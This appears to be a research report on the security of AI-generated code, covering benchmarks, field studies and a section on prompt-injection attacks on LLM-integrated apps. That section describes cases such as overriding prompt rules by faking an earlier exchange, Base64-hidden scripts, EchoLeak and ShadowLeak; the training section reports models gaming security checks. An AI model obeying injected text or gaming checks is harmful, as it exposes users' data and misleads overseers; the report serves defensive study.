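Selecting code for functionality raised the working rate by up to 8.2 points and the secure rate by at most 3.7 points. Nearly three quarters of the 8.2-point gain was working code that could be exploited. Of the 13 methods, only path tracing beat the bare file by a statistically significant margin, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about 5.6 points.

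Yu and colleagues removed parts of the experts' selection of code to see which mattered. The secure rate fell by 8.1 points without the project's safe functions, 6.7 without the input checks, and 5.2 without the code that defines what is allowed. Replacing the removed code with unrelated code of the same length gave nearly the same drops, so the shorter input did not cause them. More than half of the lost secure solutions still worked but were now exploitable, and the rest stopped working.

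Showing the model more code does not solve the problem. For one search method, the secure rate rose from 13.5% with no extra code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. The larger selections contained more insecure examples as well as more useful definitions. A safeguard was also 5.9 points less effective in the middle of a 64,000-token input.

Coding agents choose what to read. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs of two agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, on the same tasks. The agents read 16 to 26 times as much of the project as an 8,000-token selection contains, but they came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the agent and model. About 71% of their searches named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The agents wrote working code more often than the same models did with the best selection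 method, but their code was not noticeably more secure.

When an agent found the safeguard and used it, its code was secure 34.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% when it never saw the safeguard. Some of this difference may arise because safeguards are easier to find in easier tasks. The agent didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where it saw it.

Even when a model is shown the right code, it can apply it wrongly. In OpenEMR, a medical records program, any logged-in user could once amend a patient's record (CVE-2022-2732). The required permission appears only in the code for a panel on another page. Models wrote 18 solutions under each condition. None was secure when they were given only the file itself, and at most three were secure when they were given code selected for function, because searches for similar code mostly found neighbouring pages that lack the check. With general security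 advice, models checked only that the user was logged in, which the attacker also is, or required administrator rights, which locked out the doctors. Only one of these solutions was secure. Path tracing produced six secure solutions, and the experts' selection produced twelve. Four of the other six solutions written with the experts' selection checked the permission only after processing the request.

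### Training that rewards working code

Wu and colleagues suggest that the focus on training agents to pass tests may partly explain why they write insecure code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. If the score depends only on functional tests, an insecure search function that builds its database query by joining strings scores as well as one that uses a parameterised query.

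The suggestion is consistent with newer models improving more in function than in security, and with agents searching mostly for functional information. However, the requests in these tests also mention only function, which could lead a model to behave this way however its developer trained it. Wu and colleagues did not test the suggestion, which would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the reward used in training.

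### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to their tasks asking for code that is also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the joint rate rose from below 25% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate rose by only 1.1 points, and its share of working code fell by 3.2 points. For the other three models, the share of working code changed by between −1.5 and +2.5 points.

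In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a similar reminder raised the secure rate by only 1.3 points and lowered the rate of working code by 1.8 points, partly because some solutions rejected legitimate input. The results may differ because the agents in the first study could read the project and run programs. The models in the second had to answer once, seeing only the unfinished file, so they could not look up a safeguard kept elsewhere.

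Longer security advice has mixed effects. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from around early 2025 on 105 functions from real Java projects. It used unit tests to check whether the code worked and CodeQL to check whether it was secure, with a panel of language models reviewing CodeQL's alarms. Adding five general rules of secure coding helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 write code that was both working and secure, and their code worked no less often. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same rules cut the share of code that worked from 16.2% to 9.5%.

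Wang and colleagues also found that adding related project code made the generated code work more often but hardly changed its security. Without help, no model exceeded 6% on the joint measure of function and security, and the best result with added code was 7.6%, or eight tasks. With numbers this small, two or three tasks can decide which method looks best. More than half of the tasks involve a single weakness, log injection.

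Yu and colleagues found that irrelevant code in the input had little effect on security. Up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code raised the share of exploitable solutions by at most 0.9 points, and security-themed code from another project changed the secure rate by 0.3 points. Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project had a larger effect, lowering the secure rate by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise protective code partly by its name.

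### Repeated rounds of improvement

Users often ask a model to improve code several times in a row. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested this with ten short C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. For each of four kinds of request, GPT-4o revised each program ten times, working from its previous version with no human corrections in between. The researchers counted 158 vulnerabilities after requests for new features, 124 after requests for speed, 67 after general requests for better code, and 38 after requests for security.

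GPT-4o removed a memory function's bounds check in the first round of revision when asked to make the function faster. It often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or used the standard ones incorrectly, when asked to improve security. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

A program that starts with no known flaws cannot improve by this count. The programs also became more complicated, and each 10% increase in complexity went with about 14% more vulnerabilities, so some of the rise may reflect more code. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 such chains with the same model, and 43.7% had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. That share was 28.6% when the requests explicitly asked for stronger security.

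Repeated security reviews can help when the original code has flaws. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed and corrected their own code, roughly a quarter to a third of which was initially vulnerable. The share of secure code rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, though later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs.

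*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports that the rate of correct and secure code fell by 20% to 27%, even for the best models, when a task was spread over several requests. It also reports that longer input alone does not explain the drop.

### Feedback from scanners and attacks

A developer can check each version of the code, most obviously with a scanner, and send the findings back to the model instead of trusting the model's own review. But when Chen and colleagues rejected every revision that added a scanner alarm, the share of cases in which the code quietly lost a protection rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. A typical loss is a deleted validation function, which leaves no dangerous pattern for a scanner to match. That explains why such revisions were accepted, but not why they became more common. Rejecting revisions with visible flaws may have left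 more room for hidden ones. The percentages also depend on a language model's review of the final code.

Chen and colleagues then had their system list the protective functions and checks in the code and reject any revision that removed one. With this and other safeguards, the rate fell to 2.1%.

Le and colleagues built FALCON, a system that attacks the code a coding agent writes. For each function the agent changed, a language model writes small scripts that call it with hostile input. FALCON discards scripts that fake a result, for example by replacing the function under test with their own. It runs the others in an isolated environment and records what the program does. It looks for a crash, applies 21 fixed rules for signs of a successful attack, and passes unclear cases to a language model. If an attack succeeds, the agent receives the script, the record and the reason, and tries again.

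To compare FALCON with other kinds of feedback, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini five rounds on CWEval, a set of 119 short security-critical tasks. They graded the results with tests that none of the feedback systems could see. The gains are in percentage points:

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
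| Language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model writing tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, GPT-5.4 mini went from 61.3% to 86.6% on hidden tests that require code to be both working and secure. When a language model read the code, GPT-5.4 mini learned to write code that this model accepted, but its programs were no more secure.

The gains are much smaller in large projects. On SusVibes, FALCON raised the secure rates of four models by 3.2 to 5.0 points and their functional rates by 0.7 to 2.5 points. GPT-5.4's secure rate, for instance, rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. Solutions to CWEval tasks average about ten lines, so an attacking script has far less to explore there. FALCON also adds computing time, since each task can take five rounds of attacks and repairs, and it finds only the flaws that its scripts trigger.

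### Training with security rewards

The same checks can serve as a reward during training, so that the model later writes safer code without feedback. Le and colleagues trained two small open Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the reward came from functional tests and half from a security check. With a static analyser as the check, the larger model wrote working and secure code on 57.1% of the hidden tests. The figure was 54.5% with a second model that scores code for security, and 68.7% with FALCON. Combining FALCON with one of the other two checks raised it to 70.9% or 77.3%, depending on the check.

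When the static analyser or the scoring model was the only check, the smaller model's reward kept rising, but its results on the hidden tests eventually fell. It had become better at scoring well on the check than at writing secure code. Combining the two checks did not solve the problem, but adding FALCON to either one raised the results well above those from that check alone.

FALCON's fixed rules penalise code during training only when they detect a successful attack. Le and colleagues chose this because false alarms would teach a model to reject legitimate input. None of the six rewards they tested used functional tests alone, so the experiment shows that the choice of security reward matters, but not that rewarding only working code causes insecurity. The experiment did not include frontier models.

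### Rules that nobody wrote down

Each remedy addresses particular causes. Better selection of project code helps when a model would otherwise miss safeguards it hasn't read, but selecting code by path tracing achieved less than half the gain of the experts' selection. Yu and colleagues recommend scanning examples before showing them to a model. This might reduce copying from insecure examples, but they did not test it. Reminders, attack feedback and security rewards help most with general precautions that a model can already apply, such as bounds checks or a library's safe mode.

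Reminders do much less for rules specific to one product. With the reminder from Wu and colleagues, three of the models reached about 50% on memory errors, file paths and unsafe loading of data, but all stayed near the bottom on withholding data and refusing addresses. Judging whether an attack succeeded is difficult for a similar reason. If a logged-in user changes a patient's record, a record of the program's behaviour may look the same whether or not that user had permission, so the judge also needs to know the rule.

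In 99 of the 145 tasks built by Yu and colleagues, the security rule follows from code elsewhere in the project, and in 38 it follows from the description and the unfinished file. In the other eight, it follows from neither, so a model can't find the rule by searching the project and can only guess or remember it. The web shop would be such a case if neither the request nor the code recorded whether a shop assistant may look up every customer's orders.

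## Is AI-written code less safe in real projects?

In the closest comparison so far, code from AI agents contained insecure patterns about as often per line as code from people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging) from five coding agents and from people for eight insecure patterns, such as passwords written into the code. But the search could not detect when code lacked a permission check, which models often leave out in laboratory tests. Most other field studies have no human code to compare with, or cannot reliably tell which code is human.

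Benchmarks test unedited, unreviewed code on tasks where flaws are likely, so their pass rates are not enough to show whether AI-written code is less safe in real projects. Field studies examine the code that people actually put into their projects, but researchers must first work out which code a model wrote, and few projects record this.

### Working out who wrote the code

Programmers save changes to a project in units called commits, each with a message and a named author. Many coding agents sign their commits. Claude Code ends the message with a line, called a trailer, that names Claude as co-author, and GitHub's Copilot agent commits from its own account. Most field studies identify AI-written code by these signatures, which are easy to search for.

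A missing signature is only weak evidence that a person wrote the code, however. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that users can replace Claude Code's trailer with any text and can turn Cursor's off. The default setting for Copilot's trailer in Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. They also describe a pull request that changed 95 files in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no signature that could settle the matter, so a study based on signatures would count the code as human-written.

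Signatures can also overstate how much of the code a model wrote. People often edit an agent's code before or after merging it, and Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code were changed further. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of their signed commits by hand and confirmed the label on all 99 that they could examine. But they checked the same kind of metadata that their search had used, so the result confirms that the signatures were there but doesn't show how much of each commit the assistant wrote.

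Some studies instead search for comments such as "generated with ChatGPT". The dataset *LLMVul* (2026) treats these comments as weaker evidence than trailers because the developer writes them, not the tool. The search also finds only code whose developers chose to add such a comment, so students and beginners may be overrepresented, and the comments seldom mark where the model's code ends.

Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from a large set of commits and trained classifiers to recognise the agents' commits from their content. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the tests. Of the commits that the best classifier flagged, agents had signed only 33.2%, although some of the others may have been agents' unsigned work. Most of the useful clues came from the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with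 10 for human messages. The code itself helped less, and the classifiers did poorly on agents missing from their training data.

The classifier in Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *AI Code in the Wild*, has a similar problem. On a test set that was half human and half AI-written, it was right 71.8% of the time. Its error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human files as AI-written, so it would report a sizeable AI share even in a collection that had none. The study's AI shares for Java (25.4%) and C (27.3%) files are below that 29%. The study also estimates AI's contribution to the thousand most popular GitHub projects at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. The human examples date from 2008 to 2010, and models wrote the AI examples from a list of 165 tasks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell old code from new.

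### Scanning code that carries an AI label

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text files and files in languages they could not scan, they kept 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. They then dropped 586 of these because the phrase was not in a comment, including 280 where it was in an import statement, a line that loads other code.

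CodeQL found at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python files, about 9% for JavaScript, and 2.5% to 7.1% for TypeScript, depending on the AI tool. The 7.1% figure comes from two of 28 Copilot files.

These rates are much lower than the 40% that Pearce and colleagues measured for Copilot, but Schreiber and Tippe scanned files that people had labelled as AI-generated instead of setting tasks that invite a weakness. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT in early 2024 or before, so the study mostly covers one product from an early period. They also counted everything after the labelling comment as the model's work. The median distance from that comment to the first security finding was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines.

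The paper also concludes that Copilot writes safer Python than ChatGPT, with 1,739 lines of code per weakness against 399. But dividing each tool's total lines of Python by its total weaknesses, using the paper's own figures, reverses the order, with 163 lines per weakness for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT.

To follow AI-written code over time, Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They ran scanners on each changed file as it was before and after the commit, and counted a problem as introduced only if it was new and on a changed line. They then checked whether each introduced problem was still in the latest version of the project.

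Most of the 484,366 problems were matters of style and upkeep, such as unused variables. The scanners raised 22,687 security alarms, in 1.7% of the commits. Some were serious mistakes. In a data analysis tool from Microsoft, Copilot added a function that put a table name from the user straight into an SQL query, the same mistake as in the web shop's search function. A maintainer removed it several weeks later. Other alarms may be harmless. More than a third of the security alarms came from a rule about file paths built from several parts, which are dangerous only if an outsider controls one of the parts. Liu and colleagues checked 99 alarms of all kinds by hand and judged 85.9% to be real problems, but most alarms concern style, so this rate is weak evidence of how accurate the security rules are.

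AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. That alone doesn't show that assistants do worse than people, because growing projects get new alarms whoever writes the code. But the same commits removed slightly more style problems than they introduced, so growth probably doesn't explain everything. Style problems may be easier to spot and fix.

Of all the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If maintainers fixed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Maintainers therefore seem to fix most problems early or not at all, although the older commits may differ in other ways. The paper does not report these shares separately for security problems, so it is unclear how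 long those last.

Liu and colleagues chose not to compare AI-written code with human-written code. Developers can use a model without leaving a trace, and the researchers considered a human baseline that might contain AI code worse than no baseline.

Wang, Yu and colleagues compared AI and human vulnerabilities by running their classifier on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. They attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. The median severity score was 7.0 for AI and 7.1 for people. An attacker could reach 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. The classifier is so unreliable that each group contains many flaws that belong in the other, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. The similar severity scores are therefore weak evidence that the flaws are equally severe. The paper's results on repairs are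 also hard to reconcile. In one part, Wang, Yu and colleagues report that, in every language, AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed. Later, they report that AI's share of fixes was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than its share of introductions in 2022 and generally stayed higher afterwards.

### Counting the CVEs that AI-written code caused

A different approach is to trace known vulnerabilities back to the author of the faulty code. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, does this for advisories from May 2025 onwards. For each advisory, the system looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced it. If that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, the system uses a language model to assess, from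 the fix, whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026, the tracker had 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity. One is CVE-2026-33890 in MyTube, a program whose code, written with Claude Code, let anyone become an administrator without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported 6 new cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article from summer 2026, still gave the total as 78, but its data end in March, so they don't show whether the rise continued.

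The total is a minimum. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the system had scanned came with a fix it could trace. Tracing is also harder when the fix only adds a missing check, because there may be no faulty line to follow back. A commit without a signature never reaches the last step. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. It seemed to be largely AI-written, but someone had stripped out most of the signatures, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number across open-source software was probably between 400 and 700.

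Dividing 78 by 46,831 does not show that AI causes fewer than one in 500 vulnerabilities. Zhao warned against reading the figures as a ratio, since the team does not know who wrote the code behind the rest. Many vulnerabilities that became public in this period also date from before coding agents existed, so a low share for AI would be expected even if agents wrote much worse code than people.

The figures for individual tools are misleading for a similar reason. Claude Code accounts for eight of the ten most recent cases on the tracker's front page, and five of those eight are in OpenClaw. Claude Code signs its commits unless the user changes the setting, so its flaws are easier to count than those of a tool that leaves no trace. Zhao said in Georgia Tech's announcement, *Bad Vibes*, that the vulnerabilities "lead to breaches", but the tracker's list does not show whether anyone has exploited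 them.

### Comparing AI with people

Experiments avoid the problem of attribution because researchers decide who gets help from a model. Two early experiments had partly conflicting results. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote more vulnerabilities than a control group and were more confident in their solutions. Sandoval and colleagues did not find this harm, and Schreiber and Tippe summarise that study as finding better security in the group with AI.

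The tasks may explain part of the difference. Perry and colleagues gave participants several separate security problems in different programming languages. Sandoval and colleagues had students write one C program to manage a shopping list, where the main danger is a memory error. Models handle memory errors comparatively well, at least in the much later tests by Wu and colleagues. Both experiments used models from before ChatGPT, and participants worked on small exercises that no colleague reviewed.

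Panorama describes a newer experiment whose result is closer to Perry's on confidence. Forty-four professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how well the code worked but did not significantly improve its security, and many of the developers did not notice that their solutions were still insecure.

Among the studies here, only Kraishan's compares AI-written code in real projects with human code without depending on a classifier. He started with 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. He then searched the lines added in the 8,933 pull requests that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code for text patterns typical of eight weaknesses.

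At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Most of the gap came from two weaknesses. Passwords and keys written into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' requests and 2.2% of the human ones, and commands that run text as code appeared in 0.2% and 0.8%. The agents differed more from each other than from people. The rate was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code, though the Claude Code figure is based on only 241 pull requests. Per added line, every agent was close to the human rate.

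Kraishan also measured how often maintainers reverted a merged change within 90 days. They reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate.

This baseline has weaknesses too. Kraishan describes the human pull requests as coming from the same projects as the agents' requests, but this is true of only part of the data. The 810 projects with both kinds contain 9,750 agent requests, while the comparison of reverts includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of the Codex requests come from projects with no human requests in the sample. Maintainers of those projects may have different habits. People also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may keep the riskier work for themselves.

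Some of the code labeled human may also be AI-written. Kraishan drew his sample from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, and Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% of the collection's requests labeled human contain an AI agent's identifier. Reclassifying those as AI-written would hardly change the result. The larger uncertainty is how many of the remaining requests contain AI-written code without an identifier.

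A text search can find a password in the code or a query that joins strings, but it cannot detect that the web shop's search function should have checked who was asking. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models almost always failed when the program had to withhold certain data. If agents do worse than people on such rules in real projects, Kraishan's method would miss it. Agents may also do no worse, since human programmers forget these checks too. No field study has measured the difference.

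Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code needs more maintenance. Kraishan found that files changed by agents needed no more follow-up work per changed line than files changed by people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares probable AI code with matched human code and reports that commits with AI involvement were smaller but needed more changes afterwards.

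### The same rate over more code

Even if agents and people make mistakes at the same rate per line, projects will accumulate more vulnerabilities if agents increase the amount of code. In Kraishan's sample, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Claude Code's rate of insecure patterns per line was only slightly higher than the human rate, but its pull requests were twice as likely to contain one. The rate per request is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to merge.

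Agents seem to be adding to human work more than replacing it. Horikawa and colleagues compared commits to the same 1,226 projects over two periods of 15 months. From September 2023 to December 2024, people made 2.51 million commits. From June 2025 to August 2026, commits without an agent's signature rose to 2.65 million, and agents signed another 170,000, for a total increase of about 12%. If every commit carried the same risk, the projects would have about 12% more new flaws to find, with perhaps no more maintainers than before. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI, and the researchers chose only projects that were active in both periods and had used an agent at least once.

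Reviewers are the people most likely to catch these flaws before release, and they need more time for large changes. In Kraishan's data, pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with 1 to 4 hours for the other agents. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews. If a project merges more code without adding reviewers, its reviewers will have less time for each line, and its flaw rate could rise even if the model's code is no worse than that of the programmers it assists.

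## What goes wrong when a program acts on a model's output without checking it?

If a program sends a model's answer straight to a database, browser or command shell, anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to do some of what the program can do. An attacker may be able to read other customers' orders, run a script in a visitor's browser or take over the server. Most of these flaws are familiar types, such as SQL injection, that attackers now reach through the model. In tests, rules in the prompt and filters on the text stopped only some attacks. Limits that the program enforces, such as using a database account that cannot delete anything, work regardless of what the model writes, but each prevents only certain kinds of harm.

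### From outside text to a command

The web shop's assistant sends the model the customer's question together with the program's instructions. The database then runs whatever query the model writes, with the shop's permissions. The query doesn't show whether the shop or the customer wanted it.

Most attacks that exploit unchecked model output start with prompt injection. Developers can add rules to the prompt, but the attacker's text is part of the same input and may override them.

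According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Perez and Ribeiro described direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model, in 2022. Greshake and colleagues extended it in 2023 to indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text where a model will read it, such as in a product review, a web page or an email. Indirect injection can give the attacker access to more, because the text takes effect while the assistant is working for someone else, with that person's login and data.

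The harm depends on what the program does with the model's output. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a security company's account of a flaw it had found, calls a prompt injection "isolated" if the model only produces text for a reader, and "integrated" if the program can run commands or make decisions based on that text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares improper output handling to the older mistake of passing a user's text to another component without neutralising it. With improper output handling, the model writes the harmful text instead of the attacker, and other components often use it automatically.

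Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually doesn't create the underlying flaw. In some programs, the model acts as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Researchers disagree about whether prompt injection alone counts as a vulnerability.

This can do damage without an attacker. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to delete the test orders from March, and the model's command leaves out the condition that selects test orders. The database then deletes every order from March. Models do make such mistakes. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models as database assistants and found two too unreliable for a version that could run several queries per question. For instance, they called tools that did not exist or put queries in the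 wrong place. The larger proprietary models made fewer errors. A filter that looks for hostile input would not catch these errors, because the input is harmless.

### Browsers and databases

A chat page is vulnerable to cross-site scripting if it inserts the model's answer without first converting special characters such as angle brackets. A script in the answer then runs with the reader's login. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 against the AI company DeepSeek's chat service. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the input contained the script in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked the model to decode it. A filter searching the input for a script would have missed it. The page then displayed the decoded answer as HTML, and the script could read the user's login token. If a program saves such an answer in a support ticket, the script can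 run later for whoever opens the ticket.

The main early study on databases is by Pedro and colleagues, who built a chatbot for a job advertisement site using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. LangChain inserted the user's question into a template, GPT-3.5 wrote a query, the database ran it, and GPT-3.5 turned the result into an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything. With LangChain's standard template, a plain English request to change another user's phone number or list the whole user table worked in all 30 attempts.

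The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one allowing only queries that read data and the other allowing only data about the current user. A simple order to ignore the first rule and delete a table failed, but it worked every time when the surrounding text imitated a record of an earlier, successful exchange. To get past the second rule, the attacker only had to claim to be the user whose data they wanted.

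The researchers also planted text in job advertisements. One advertisement made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This worked in every attempt on the simple version and in 60% of attempts on the version that could run several queries. Another advertisement made the version with several queries change a victim's email address and then answer the victim's original question without mentioning the change. This attack failed on GPT-4, and two other models changed the address but did not hide the change properly. The other attacks worked on every model that could reliably run the chatbot, although the researchers rewrote some of them for each model.

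A fixed, correctly written query can also leak data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a published case from 2025 in which a shop's chatbot passed order numbers to a lookup function. The function did not check whether the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an attacker could try one after another.

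### Code that the model writes

Developers often have a model answer a calculation by writing a short program, which the application then runs. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website for complex mathematical problems, where an attacker can word a problem so that the generated program does something else, such as encrypting a connected database. LangChain's LLMMathChain component worked the same way, and a flaw in it, recorded as CVE-2023-29374, let an attacker run code.

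Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for the same pattern systematically. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that connect the functions app developers use with functions that execute code. They used it to find 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 13 of these vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers. An attacker could trigger 17 of them through a prompt. The other three needed a prepared file or a direct request to the program.

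The team then attacked 51 publicly available apps that seemed likely to contain such flaws. They ran their own code on 16 and achieved SQL injection on another. On 14 they could take lasting control of the server, and on four of those they could gain full administrator rights. The overall success rate was 33%, or 45% excluding the 13 apps where the attack failed because the app was malfunctioning. These rates don't apply to AI apps in general, because the researchers chose apps that probably executed generated code. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 apps whose source code they could read, but only 3 of the 27 whose code they could not.

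Vanna, a Python library that answers questions about a database, had a less obvious flaw of this type. The model wrote a query and the database ran it. By default, the library then asked the model for Python code to draw a chart of the result, and ran that code too. JFrog found that this second request contained the user's question and the generated query. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a valid query that only returned a piece of text. The query would have passed a check on the SQL, but the chart code would still have carried out the instructions.

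After JFrog reported the flaw, Vanna's maintainer published a guide to using the library more safely. Tong Liu, the first author of the LLMSmith study, had found the same problem independently. The flaw has two identifiers, CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826, so a count of CVE records includes it twice.

### Web requests and files

A server can often reach pages that the public can't, such as an administration page that only accepts requests from the same machine. Server-side request forgery is a weakness that lets an outsider make the server fetch an address they choose. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert ticket site whose assistant looks up events by fetching web addresses, and they deliberately did not restrict which addresses it could fetch. In the chat, they asked it to fetch pages that list users' personal details or delete accounts. In April 2026, they tried four kinds of attack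 on each of seven models, ten times per attack. Meta's Llama 3.3 complied in all 40 attempts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

A request can also carry data out. When a program displays an image from another website, it requests the image automatically, and the site's owner sees the full address requested, including any data added to it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used a request of this general kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker only had to send an email, and the user did not have to do anything. When Copilot retrieved the email while working, the email's text led Copilot to collect other company data and put it into a request that the attacker could observe.

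Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3, and NVD rated it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes the attack as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. The exploit worked on the actual product, but Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that still required the user to click a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into the link in invisible characters. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing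 them. The request came from the research service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen no trace of it. The developers fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of public victims.

If the model chooses a file name, the program may read or overwrite a file it was never meant to touch. The classic weakness is path traversal, in which the file name leads out of the intended folder. Code that the model writes can also access such files directly. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, ran generated code in a sandbox (a restricted environment), but the code could still read and write files (CVE-2023-40976). Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, ran code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, but an attacker could break out by overwriting the container's configuration file (CVE-2023-37273).

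### A sales assistant with five defences

Suppose the web shop's merchant wants a more capable assistant. The model writes SQL to answer customers' questions, reads the results, and may then write another query. It can also write Python code for a chart, write the answer shown on the page, and prepare refunds. In the first version, all of this runs with the shop's full permissions.

An attacker posts a kettle review that contains instructions for the model. Another customer asks which kettle is best, and the model reads the review before it decides what to do next. It might then write a query that deletes orders, a query for everybody's addresses, chart code that copies the shop's passwords, a script for the customer's browser, or a refund to the attacker. Each of the following defences removes some of these possibilities:

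| Defence | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Generated queries delete or change orders | They read every customer's orders |
| Short list of allowed queries | Queries reach other customers' orders | The model picks the wrong query or item |
| Output encoding | A script in the answer runs in the browser | The answer is false or includes a harmful link |
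| Sandbox without network or shop files | Chart code copies passwords or contacts an attacker | The chart is wrong, or the sandbox has a flaw |
| Human approval | A refund goes out automatically | An employee approves a bad refund |

The list of allowed queries changes the design most, because the model no longer writes SQL. It returns the name of a query and an item, and the program does the rest:

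```python
if choice.name == "my_orders":
    db.execute("SELECT date, price FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?",
               (logged_in_customer, choice.item))
elif choice.name == "product_price":
    db.execute("SELECT price FROM products WHERE item = ?", (choice.item,))
else:
    refuse()
```

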